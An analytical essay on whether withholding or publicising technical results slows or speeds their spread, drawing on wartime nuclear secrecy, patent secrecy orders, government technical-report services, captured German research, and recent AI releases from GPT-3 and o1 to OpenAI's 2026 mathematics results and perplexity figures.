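In 1942 Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover a new form of fission two years earlier, was serving in the Red Army when he looked through some recent foreign journals. The American ones had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics, and he concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a Soviet one. A 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books tells this story, and adds that it is not clear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself.

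Flerov had a special reason to notice the gap, since he would have expected Americans to respond to his own discovery, but others could have noticed it too. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee could keep a result out of the journals, but an expert reader could still see that the whole subject had disappeared.

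Flerov could infer from the missing papers that there was a project, but not how it worked. Soviet intelligence had found out much more, and earlier. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible within a few years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, passed the report on, and it reached Moscow in October, six months before Flerov's letter. Nobody acted on it. The German army was driving towards the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the intelligence services, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work arrived by another route. Soviet scientists had also pressed him to act, according to the archive summary of a 1944 letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the project's scientific director.

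When Igor Kurchatov read the British report that autumn, he judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He could not tell the other physicists where his information came from. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, and his colleagues then did the research themselves.

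Publication rules did not affect this route, because the British report was a secret government document. Holloway thinks the Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. Even with it, the project stayed small until the end of the war. In May 1945 its leaders asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory; by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000. The largest obstacle during the war was the low priority Stalin gave the project, so American self-censorship probably added little to the Soviet delay.

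### Secrecy orders on wartime patents

Any estimate of what the physicists achieved by withholding papers in 1940 is partly guesswork, because we can't observe what would have happened if they had published. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a wartime programme that allows real comparisons. In July 1940 Congress authorised the Patent Office to withhold patents and order inventors to keep their applications secret. Examiners forwarded applications related to national defence to a special office, where staff from up to four agencies reviewed them. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all of them had to agree to lift it. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and seek payment if the patent was eventually granted. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

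The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered inventions such as radar, code machines and synthetic rubber. The office lifted most of them on 30 November 1945, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He could not just compare them with other patents, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. But most secrecy orders ended at the same time, so an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each filing year with open patents from the same field and year, and looked at how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He also examined 13,131 patents that officials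 had reviewed and left open, to check that the review itself did not cause the difference. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after 1945.

Gross tested whether the orders prevented disclosure by tracing 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war through the text of other patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, the use of words from secret patents did not rise relative to the others in either source. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, the use of words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret did not jump. Gross concludes that the orders were fairly effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view. His test cannot detect what foreign spies obtained. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the orders from the effects of military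 classification, which was in force at the same time, and the government's release of wartime reports after 1945.

Gross found harm to later invention in patent citations, the references a patent makes to earlier work, but only among firms and inventors without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than comparable open ones, against an average of 86%. That estimate is only borderline statistically significant. By 1945, secret patents' chance of being cited had risen by 12.9 points relative to open ones, a statistically firmer result. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work but didn't permanently prevent it.

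The full sample shows no such effect, and neither do contractors' patents, possibly because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. The NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, a 2019 digest of Gross's earlier working paper, reported without qualification that compulsory secrecy reduced follow-on invention, but the later version of the paper supports a narrower claim.

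Secrecy also made firms less likely to patent in the same field after the war. Gross compared patent holders that had received at least one secrecy order. Those whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than those with almost none secret, after allowing for their patenting record in the early 1930s. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. It was larger for small firms and for those without government contracts, and firms with the highest share of secret applications accounted for most of it. Some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time.

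Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical maker, for 572 new chemical terms from patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from patents that officials had not reviewed. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

These figures come from a single war and have other limits. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross could not count earlier ones. A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is less likely because he would then expect large firms to react more than small ones, but they reacted less. He also cannot say how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

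Both cases show that people who controlled publication, at a journal or the Patent Office, could keep results out of print for as long as five years. Gross found that secrecy also did harm, more so the longer it lasted, and mostly to firms without a government customer. His figures exclude the Manhattan Project, so they don't measure the harm done by withholding fission results, though Britain's neglect of carbon suggests there was some.

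## How did government technical information services work, and did their reports change what industry did?

In 1945 the United States government wanted industry to use five years of research that it had kept out of print. On 8 June President Truman created the Publication Board to release secret scientific and technical work that federal agencies had done or paid for. The board was the first in a line of American technical information services. It began work while thousands of wartime secrecy orders on patents were still in force.

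The board's powers were limited. *Executive Order 9568*, as published by the Truman Library, let the board's chairman recommend releasing research even if the agency that had classified it objected, but gave the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy the final say. Unlike the wartime patent rules, the order gave civilian agencies no veto. The President could also close a whole field to the board.

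In August, Truman (1945) extended the scheme to enemy information with *Executive Order 9604*, which called for "prompt, public, free and general dissemination". The order covered industrial processes and methods as well as weapons, so it applied to a German dye maker's trade secrets.

The Allies began collecting this material before the war ended. *The 'PB' Collection* (Green, Hull and Scala, 2002) describes how teams of scientists and industrial experts followed the Allied armies, seized documents and equipment, and questioned the staff of laboratories and factories. An American team visiting a commercial site had to include representatives of at least two competing companies. The experts sent their findings to the intelligence organisations rather than to their employers. This stopped any one company from keeping the papers to itself, though the experts presumably remembered what they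 had seen.

### One report's path through the Publication Board

Ralph Shaw, in *The Publication Board* (1946), explained to fellow librarians what happened to a report once it reached Washington:

1. An agency sent in the report, usually with a recommendation on whether to declassify it. The board gave it a number and locked it away.
2. The board considered the recommendation and decided with the Army and Navy whether to release the report.
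3. If they released it, the board's library staff wrote a catalogue entry and an abstract, unless the report came with one.
4. The board printed the abstract in a weekly bulletin, with the price of a microfilm or photographic copy.
5. The report itself went to whichever government library covered its subject. At first these were the Library of Congress, the Army Medical Library and the Department of Agriculture Library.
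6. A reader ordered a copy by number. The board obtained it from the library and charged what it cost to make.

The board therefore printed very few reports. Shaw wrote that the board took publication to mean "announcing or making known", because most reports were too specialised to justify a print run. The main exceptions were some 500 to 1,000 reports by the expert teams that had inspected enemy sites. The board also encouraged agencies to give away spare copies of their own formerly secret publications, and by mid-December 1945 more than 400 titles had gone to libraries around the country this way.

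There was too much material for anything more thorough. Estimates ran to tens of thousands of tons, and Shaw calculated that microfilming 10,000 tons would take at least 100 camera teams more than fifty years. Much of it existed only in manuscript or as a single poor microfilm, and nobody had a complete catalogue.

Shaw also admitted that a large part of the material might be worthless. The board left it to the people who would apply the knowledge to pick out the best reports, with help from librarians at companies and research institutes. In effect, it publicised everything about equally, so a manufacturer could learn from the publicity that a report existed but not whether it was worth reading.

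### From a wartime board to a sales service

The board's successors kept its basic method for decades. The dates below come from the National Technical Information Service's *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, a filing from the early 1980s.

| Year | Body | Legal basis | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Publication Board | Executive orders | Began releasing wartime and captured research |
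| 1946 | Office of Technical Services | Commerce Department decision | Combined the work of the board and other offices |
| 1950 | Office of Technical Services | Act of Congress | Gained a statutory duty to run a national clearinghouse |
| 1964 | Clearinghouse for Federal Scientific and Technical Information | Commerce Department decision, on the advice of a federal science council | Expanded the clearinghouse |
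| 1970 | National Technical Information Service (NTIS) | Commerce Department order | Took over the clearinghouse and also helped distribute business statistics |

The Office of Technical Services' 1946 brief included helping manufacturers by "furnishing solutions to technical problems", according to *National Technical Information Service*, a profile on a Kent State University site, but its main output was reports. As the stock of wartime secrets ran down, unclassified research by federal agencies and their contractors replaced it, and declassification became a much smaller part of the office's work.

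By 1980 NTIS was processing 270 new reports a day. Its staff catalogued and indexed each one, wrote an abstract and entered the details in a database. The abstract appeared in one or more of 26 subject newsletters and in a fortnightly journal for librarians. A company could pick from 500 subject categories and automatically receive every new report in those it picked on microfiche, sheets of film that each held many tiny pages. It could also have a specialist search the database, or buy one of more than 1,000 ready-made searches on topics such as solar heating.

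The collection held over 1.2 million titles. In 1980 NTIS sold nearly six million copies to more than 100,000 customers, and its revenue of $21.8 million paid for almost all of its operations. The 1950 act required the service to recover its costs through fees as far as feasible.

Later audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, suggest that those six million sales were spread very unevenly. In 2001 GAO found that NTIS had sold at least one copy of only about 8% of its 2.5 million reports. About 1% of the 1.8 million reports more than twelve years old had sold since 1995. Agencies also often failed to send NTIS their reports, although the law required it. Some didn't know about the law, and others saw no point in paying to transfer reports that they already offered free on their own websites.

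GAO's *National Technical Information Service's Dissemination of Technical Reports Needs Congressional Attention* (2012) used a random sample of 384 of the roughly 841,500 reports that NTIS had added since 1990. It estimated that NTIS had distributed all of the reports published in 2009–11 at least once, but only about 21% of those more than twenty years old. These figures include reports sent automatically to subscribers, so they can't be compared directly with the 8% in 2001. They also don't show how many recipients read the reports.

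The web had meanwhile removed much of the reason to pay for NTIS reports. GAO found that 74% of the reports were readily available elsewhere, and 95% of those were free. NTIS charged $15 for an electronic copy of a single report and $2,100 a year for a subscription for an institution with up to 3,000 users. It lost an average of about $1.3 million a year on its products over most of the previous eleven years and covered the loss by selling other agencies services such as web hosting. In 1999 the Secretary of Commerce had proposed closing NTIS, and GAO now suggested that Congress reconsider whether it should charge for reports.

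NTIS has since moved further from its original purpose. Its mission, according to its *About Us* page, is to provide data services to federal agencies, although it still keeps more than three million publications.

### Services that chose their readers

NTIS would sell a report to anyone. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American bomb programme in 1947, also ran a technical information service, but who could read a report depended on what it contained. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of the materials for them and the use of those materials to generate power. Such information was secret from the start and stayed so until the commission decided that releasing it was safe.

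An Atomic Energy Commission laboratory could request a declassification review of a report, such as one on a new way to treat uranium. A scientist who knew the field then checked the report against a guide to what the commission was willing to release. If the report passed, the Technical Information Service at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, listed it in *Nuclear Science Abstracts* and supplied it to selected libraries, and the Office of Technical Services sold copies to the public. If it failed, only people with clearance and a need for it could read it, and most of them worked for the commission or its contractors.

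That shut out companies that wanted to build civilian reactors but had no contract with the commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened reactor ownership to private industry, and the commission soon began offering access permits, which let companies read classified reports. A company had to show a potential business use for confidential reports and make a stronger case for secret ones. The employees concerned needed security clearances, and the company had to store the documents under the commission's rules.

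With access permits, the commission selected companies that could probably use a report, which the Publication Board had never tried to do. It is hard to tell how much the permits sped up civilian nuclear power, because in the same years the commission also declassified a great deal of reactor research and helped pay for demonstration plants, which gave permit holders other reasons to make progress.

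The armed forces set up their own service, the Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA), in 1951. It became the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) in 1979. When contractors finished military research, they sent their reports to ASTIA, which numbered and abstracted them and announced them to registered users. Other contractors could also register once a military office had confirmed which subjects they needed for their work.

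The Defense Department now controls readership with distribution statements, which its Instruction 5230.24 sets out. The office responsible for a report marks it with one of six letters:

- A: anyone may have it.
- B: only US government agencies.
- C: US government agencies and their contractors.
- D: only the Defense Department and its US contractors.
- E: only the Defense Department itself.
- F: only people whom the responsible office, or a higher authority, approves.

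For every letter except A and F, the office also has to give a reason, such as export controls or a company's proprietary information. An unclassified report can carry any of the letters. An engineer at a firm without government contracts can obtain a report marked A, often through NTIS as well as DTIC, but not one marked C, even if it is unclassified.

This allows finer control than a choice between secret and public, and it lets results spread quickly among military suppliers while keeping them from most other people. Gross found something similar during the war, when secrecy seemed to do less harm to follow-on invention by government contractors. But capable firms outside that group may never learn that a useful report exists.

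### Absorbing foreign research, and having too much to read

A country can also build a service to collect what others publish. In 1952 the Soviet Academy of Sciences founded an institute for scientific information, known since 1955 by its Russian initials, VINITI. It gathered journals, books and patents from around the world. Thousands of scientists and engineers, many of them part-time, wrote abstracts in Russian, which VINITI published by subject in a journal called *Referativnyi Zhurnal*. A chemist at a provincial factory could find out about an American paper without reading English or seeing the original journal.

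VINITI was largely responsible for publicising American research to Soviet readers, whatever the American authors intended. An author who published quietly could not count on few people noticing if a foreign government employed people to look. But VINITI's abstracters could cover only what they could obtain, which excluded results that laboratories withheld, and they could not supply the equipment needed to use published results.

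American officials worried about falling behind this effort, and by the early 1960s they also had more reports than anyone could read. The President's Science Advisory Committee asked a panel under Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to study the problem. Its 1963 report, *Science, Government, and Information* (usually called the Weinberg report), argued that passing on information was an inseparable part of research, and that scientists could not leave it to librarians and clerks.

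The panel wanted more specialised information centres, run by working scientists who would read and judge everything in a narrow field and write reviews. An engineer could ask a centre which measurement of a metal's strength to trust, instead of receiving forty conflicting reports. The panel also asked authors to write better titles and abstracts and to avoid unnecessary publication.

This was informed opinion about what readers needed, not a measurement of what the centres achieved. But it identifies the step that Shaw's system had left to the customer. With a dual-use result, the same service could create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

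### Did the captured German reports help?

The release of German research offers a large but untidy test of how much a firm can learn from documents. In his dissertation, *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, the historian Douglas O'Reagan (2014) used archives in the United States, Britain and France to compare their programmes for taking German technology. The three countries were in very different positions, but officials in each argued about what it takes to transfer a technology. Some hoped they could copy German industry by microfilming its paperwork. Others thought that much of the technology could be learned only through hands-on work and training.

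His later book, *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), largely supports the second group. Introducing an interview with him, the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021) said that the French programme proved fruitful, while the Americans and British found their own reports relatively ineffective. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review in Physics Today, highlighted the book's finding that technology transfer cannot succeed without people who have the relevant skills.

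O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* describes how investigators searched Germany for patents, blueprints and trade secrets, and sometimes for skilled workers. As British officials learned how hard it was to transfer technology in writing, they shifted the programme towards know-how and a more self-interested policy. A written report is easy to copy, so it can help foreign competitors as much as the country that paid for it, whereas a German engineer can work in only one factory at a time. O'Reagan has since concluded that countries that want to exchange know-how should exchange students and scholars.

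His historical evidence does not measure how much the reports raised output or sped up new products. France's economy and diplomatic position also differed from those of Britain and the United States, so its attention to people may not be the only reason for its greater success.

American firms may also have learned so little because, in some cases, their own technology was already as good as Germany's. One chapter of O'Reagan's dissertation concerns "the myth of German technological superiority". If a company already had an equally good process, a report on the German one would have been of little use, even with its author there to explain it. Readers may therefore have found a report disappointing because they lacked the know-how to use it or because they had nothing to learn from it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the first kind of reader falls below the Goldilocks zone and the second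 above it.

Some reports may also have been useful decades later. Green and colleagues say that entrepreneurs were still using processes from the collection in 2002, including ways of making synthetic fuel that had previously been uneconomical. A count of what firms did in the late 1940s would miss these later uses.

### Two studies that found larger effects

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021), by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger, examines how easier access to technical documents affected patenting. Every patent was public, but before the internet, inventors had to travel or send away for a copy if they lived far from a library that the Patent Office supplied with patents. Many more of these libraries opened in the United States after 1975. The economists compared patenting near each new library with patenting in similar regions that did not get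 one.

Local patenting rose by 8% to 20% relative to the comparison regions. Inventors near the new libraries drew more on ideas from outside their region, and patenting rose most in fields where patents convey more technical information. Both results suggest that people were learning from the documents.

However, libraries did not open at random, so a region that gained one may have been about to grow anyway, and the study's comparison with similar regions only partly corrects for this. A patent library also makes it easier to check whether an invention is new and to prepare an application, so some of the extra patents may reflect easier filing rather than more invention. The study provides stronger evidence about people who were already inventing than about people who had never worked in a laboratory.

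In the second study, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein asked whether countries in the late nineteenth century needed technical books in their own language to adopt the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. They counted technical books in different languages and used the text of British patents to identify the industries with the most to gain from British technology. They then used trade data to test whether those industries grew more competitive than others in the same country.

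The industries with the most to gain from technical knowledge outperformed others only in places that had access to it in writing. Japan is the most telling case because its access changed quickly. The Meiji government, which came to power in 1868, sponsored a huge effort to translate and write technical books in Japanese. Those industries outperformed others only after Japan had about as much technical knowledge in its own language as Germany had had in 1870. The main result is this change in which industries did well, and it can't be converted into a gain per translated book.

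Comparing industries within a country helps to rule out explanations that would have affected them all equally, such as political stability. It is less useful for ruling out other help that went to the same industries as the books. The Meiji government also hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and built model factories, so the study cannot show what the books would have achieved without that help.

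### What a report could do for its reader

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Written knowledge seems to have helped most where readers could already use it or were learning how. The patent libraries served inventors who were looking for something in particular, and American law requires a patent to describe an invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make it. The Publication Board offered firms a mass of unsorted papers, many written for other purposes. Japan translated foreign knowledge for new industries while also training people to use it.

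In 1946, a chemical company with its own laboratory could learn from a German report that a process worked at industrial scale, which raw materials it used and perhaps at what temperature it ran. The company could then skip some of its own trials. If the report was vague about one step, the company's chemists could work it out by experiment. They could also recognise a claim that was probably wrong.

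A small workshop could order the same report for the same price. An abstract service could make the report easier to find, and a Weinberg-style centre could have told the owner which of several reports to believe. But the workshop would still have lacked high-pressure equipment, a supply of the right catalyst and anyone who had run a similar plant.

The order in which a technology spreads therefore depends on more than who can read about it. When the Publication Board released a report to everyone at once, firms that already had laboratories were often best able to use it. A new library nearby could help a less well-connected inventor if he knew enough to use what he found there.

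## Does publicising a result spread it faster than publishing it quietly?

A laboratory that publicises a single result in the press reveals more than the Publication Board did with its uniform bulletins. Rivals who doubted that the result was possible learn that it is. They also see which investment succeeded and can redirect their own money. The same announcement can give some warning to people who have to defend against the technology or regulate it, as Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model did for software makers in 2026.

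The cleanest measurement of publicity's effect comes from medicine. Phillips, Kanter and colleagues (1991), in *Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community*, compared articles in a leading medical journal that the New York Times had covered with similar articles that it had not. The covered articles received about 73% more citations in their first year. A 1978 strike helped test whether journalists had just picked better papers, because it kept the newspaper off sale for twelve weeks while its staff went on preparing an edition for the archive. Articles covered only in that edition gained no extra citations. Doctors could get all of these papers equally easily, so the difference looks like an effect of publicity. However, the strike covered only a few articles, and more citations don't necessarily mean that more people can reproduce a technology.

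### The Smyth Report

In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth to write an account of the project that the government could publish once the bomb was no longer secret. President Truman approved its release on 9 August 1945, and it was in the newspapers on 12 August, six days after Hiroshima.

Smyth and Groves wanted the report published for different reasons. Smyth wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, so that voters could make informed decisions about it. Groves expected his staff to start talking and wanted to mark the limit of what they could say. His foreword warned of severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

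Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, helped draw up rules for what could go in. Roughly, information had to help readers understand the project or help American scientists in their work, and it also had to be fairly harmless. Information qualified as harmless if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a small group in a college laboratory might be able to find it out within a year. It also qualified if competent scientists could deduce it from what they already knew and from the project's success, which the explosions had already revealed.

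The rules let Smyth disclose more about physics, much of which had appeared in journals before 1940, than about chemistry and engineering. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that this is one reason people came to think of the bomb as the physicists' achievement. The rules also led Smyth to leave out much of what a rival would find slow and expensive to learn, and he said very little about the weapon itself.

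The army printed about 1,000 copies of the Smyth Report. Princeton University Press published its own edition in September, and it stayed on the bestseller list for months and sold more than 100,000 copies. Smyth also let anyone reproduce the text. In early 1946, a Moscow publisher of railway books printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. Before Princeton's edition came out, officials had removed a sentence in the army's version about a technical difficulty at the plutonium reactors. The Russian edition included that sentence, so the Soviet editors had presumably compared the two versions. The deletion may have shown them what the Americans considered sensitive, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

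Stalin had reason to believe a bomb was possible without Smyth's account. Spies had been describing the American project to Moscow for years, and Hiroshima, which Holloway treats as the turning point, removed any remaining doubt. On 20 August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee to build a bomb, too soon for Soviet scientists to have made much use of a long book in English.

The Smyth Report was more useful as a guide to where to invest, because it described which approaches the Americans had tried and which had worked on an industrial scale. Kurchatov already had much of this from the spies, but he could not tell most of his colleagues. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), stresses that Soviet scientists and engineers could read the report openly, while only a few people saw the stolen papers. The design of the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, came from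 espionage. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months the report saved, and one would be hard to make because the translation, the spies' reports and Stalin's new interest all came within about half a year.

American scientists used the report too. Many of them campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy in the winter of 1945–46, and they could cite its published facts without breaking the law. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the summer of 1946.

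### How far public sources go

From 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how much a newcomer could learn from public sources. It asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive without access to secret information. The laboratory officially concluded that they had produced a credible design on paper.

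This experiment tested what information was available, whether or not anyone had publicised it. The physicists already knew that such weapons worked, and the laboratory was paying them to look, so they started with the confidence and funding that publicity might otherwise have had to provide. They also never had to obtain material or build anything. Their success suggests that quiet publication does little to stop a determined reader, but it doesn't show how many readers would have been determined.

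### What Google and DeepMind learned from GPT-3

Ben Cottier found in his case studies for Rethink Priorities that Google and DeepMind had the means to build something like GPT-3 but were not convinced it would be worth the money. They had also not seen how predictably such models improved with size. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up its models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

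GPT-3 offers a rough way to separate publicity from publication, because the two came at different times. OpenAI posted the paper in May 2020, but excitement rose sharply only later, when people with access to the model began showing on Twitter what it could do. The essayist gwern also noticed that GPT-3 drew public attention once people could experiment with it live, although the paper had already contained the test results.

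Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months, but he could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the later excitement. He is very uncertain whether the excitement changed any particular laboratory's plans.

At the time, gwern thought that few organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, and that an arms race was even less likely. By 2022 Cottier had counted nine other models of the same kind. Some of those projects would have gone ahead anyway, but even gwern, who thought the result very important, seems to have underestimated how others would respond to it.

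Google probably learned more from hearing about GPT-3 because the model came as a surprise. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 appeared eleven months earlier than people would have expected from the trend in computing power, with a range of five to seventeen months. This estimate is weak, because it relies on two extrapolations and one researcher's offhand remark, but it fits the rest of his account.

Publicity may also have helped the followers attract sponsors, since some of them relied on donated computing power. A cloud company gave EleutherAI free use of its processors, and French research agencies provided €3 million of computing for BLOOM. Some of these sponsors might have given less if they had never heard of GPT-3.

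### o1 and R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company published test scores and a graph showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

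DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with scores close to o1's. It also published a paper on how it had trained R1 and let anyone download the weights. Alibaba and Google had also shown reasoning models by then.

The demonstration of o1 probably explains only part of DeepSeek's speed. OpenAI had revealed more than the fact that o1 worked, because the graph pointed to reinforcement learning and longer thinking as the method. DeepSeek had also published a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1, that introduced the learning algorithm it later used for R1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, but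 o1's reasoning was hidden, so this would have been a poor way to copy the reasoning itself. I can't be sure without access to DeepSeek's internal plans, but the announcement probably raised the priority of work that DeepSeek already knew how to do.

DeepSeek's R1 paper helped researchers with much less money. Academic groups had spent the autumn trying to reproduce o1 from OpenAI's hints, with limited success. Within days of R1's release, Berkeley researchers reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing.

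Publicity came late in this case too. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a report on V3, the model from which it built R1. The report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, which was surprisingly low. Specialists noticed straight away, but investors mostly didn't react until 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value that day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Rival engineers had already had the report for a month, so the publicity mainly reached people who don't read technical papers, including some who decide what to fund and regulate.

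### A rumour and 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 a rumour prompted a rival to start its own project. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on work related to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. They had a breakthrough on 15 August and news of it spread, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all those still open. The model's agents reached a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to Hindustan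 Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*.

The rumour seems to have been wrong, or at least premature. OpenAI's researchers said they later realised that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the full problem, and the two released work on three related equations. If that is right, OpenAI spent millions of dollars because it mistakenly believed the full problem had already been solved.

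People dispute how much OpenAI had heard. Buckmaster said that the company had used the same unusual approach as he and Alpöge. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that OpenAI denied seeing their work, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University traced the public rumour to 4 September, when OpenAI's agents had already been running for days. He also repeated an unconfirmed story that colleagues of Alpöge had passed the news to OpenAI, possibly with some information about methods. The episode is therefore good evidence that news of a result can redirect a rival, but weaker evidence that a rival needs only the news.

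On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists the papers, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to about one problem, the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven.

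This is full publication for mathematicians, since a proof contains what a reader needs to check it, but for rival developers it is closer to the o1 announcement. Google or Anthropic can learn the rough price and success rate, but not how OpenAI trained the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI also withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its advisers had recommended disclosing such details. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

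Such releases also show rivals which questions to ask. After OpenAI published an earlier set of ten results, thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted a claim that two other models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, had since proved one of them in ordinary chat sessions. If they did so without finding the published proof, they were already able to prove the result, and nobody had thought to ask them to.

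Human readers have gained less so far. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said of the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Attention brought quick corrections to the October release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Only about 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs.

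OpenAI also presented its openness as a way to warn mathematicians. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and that it had discussed how to inform the field so that mathematicians could prepare. The advisory group urged AI companies to publish results promptly and not to use them for marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. But OpenAI said that the group would not advise it on how fast to proceed, so mathematicians can prepare for the change but have little say in its pace.

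### Pachocki's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that developers usually guard as trade secrets, and he did so to help them agree on limits. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers test this on text that they have kept out of training. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability pᵢ, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

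L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L, using natural logarithms. Lower is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.99 a model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.76 the number is 2.1.

OpenAI measured its models on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and that the mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76. He expects further surprises at about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

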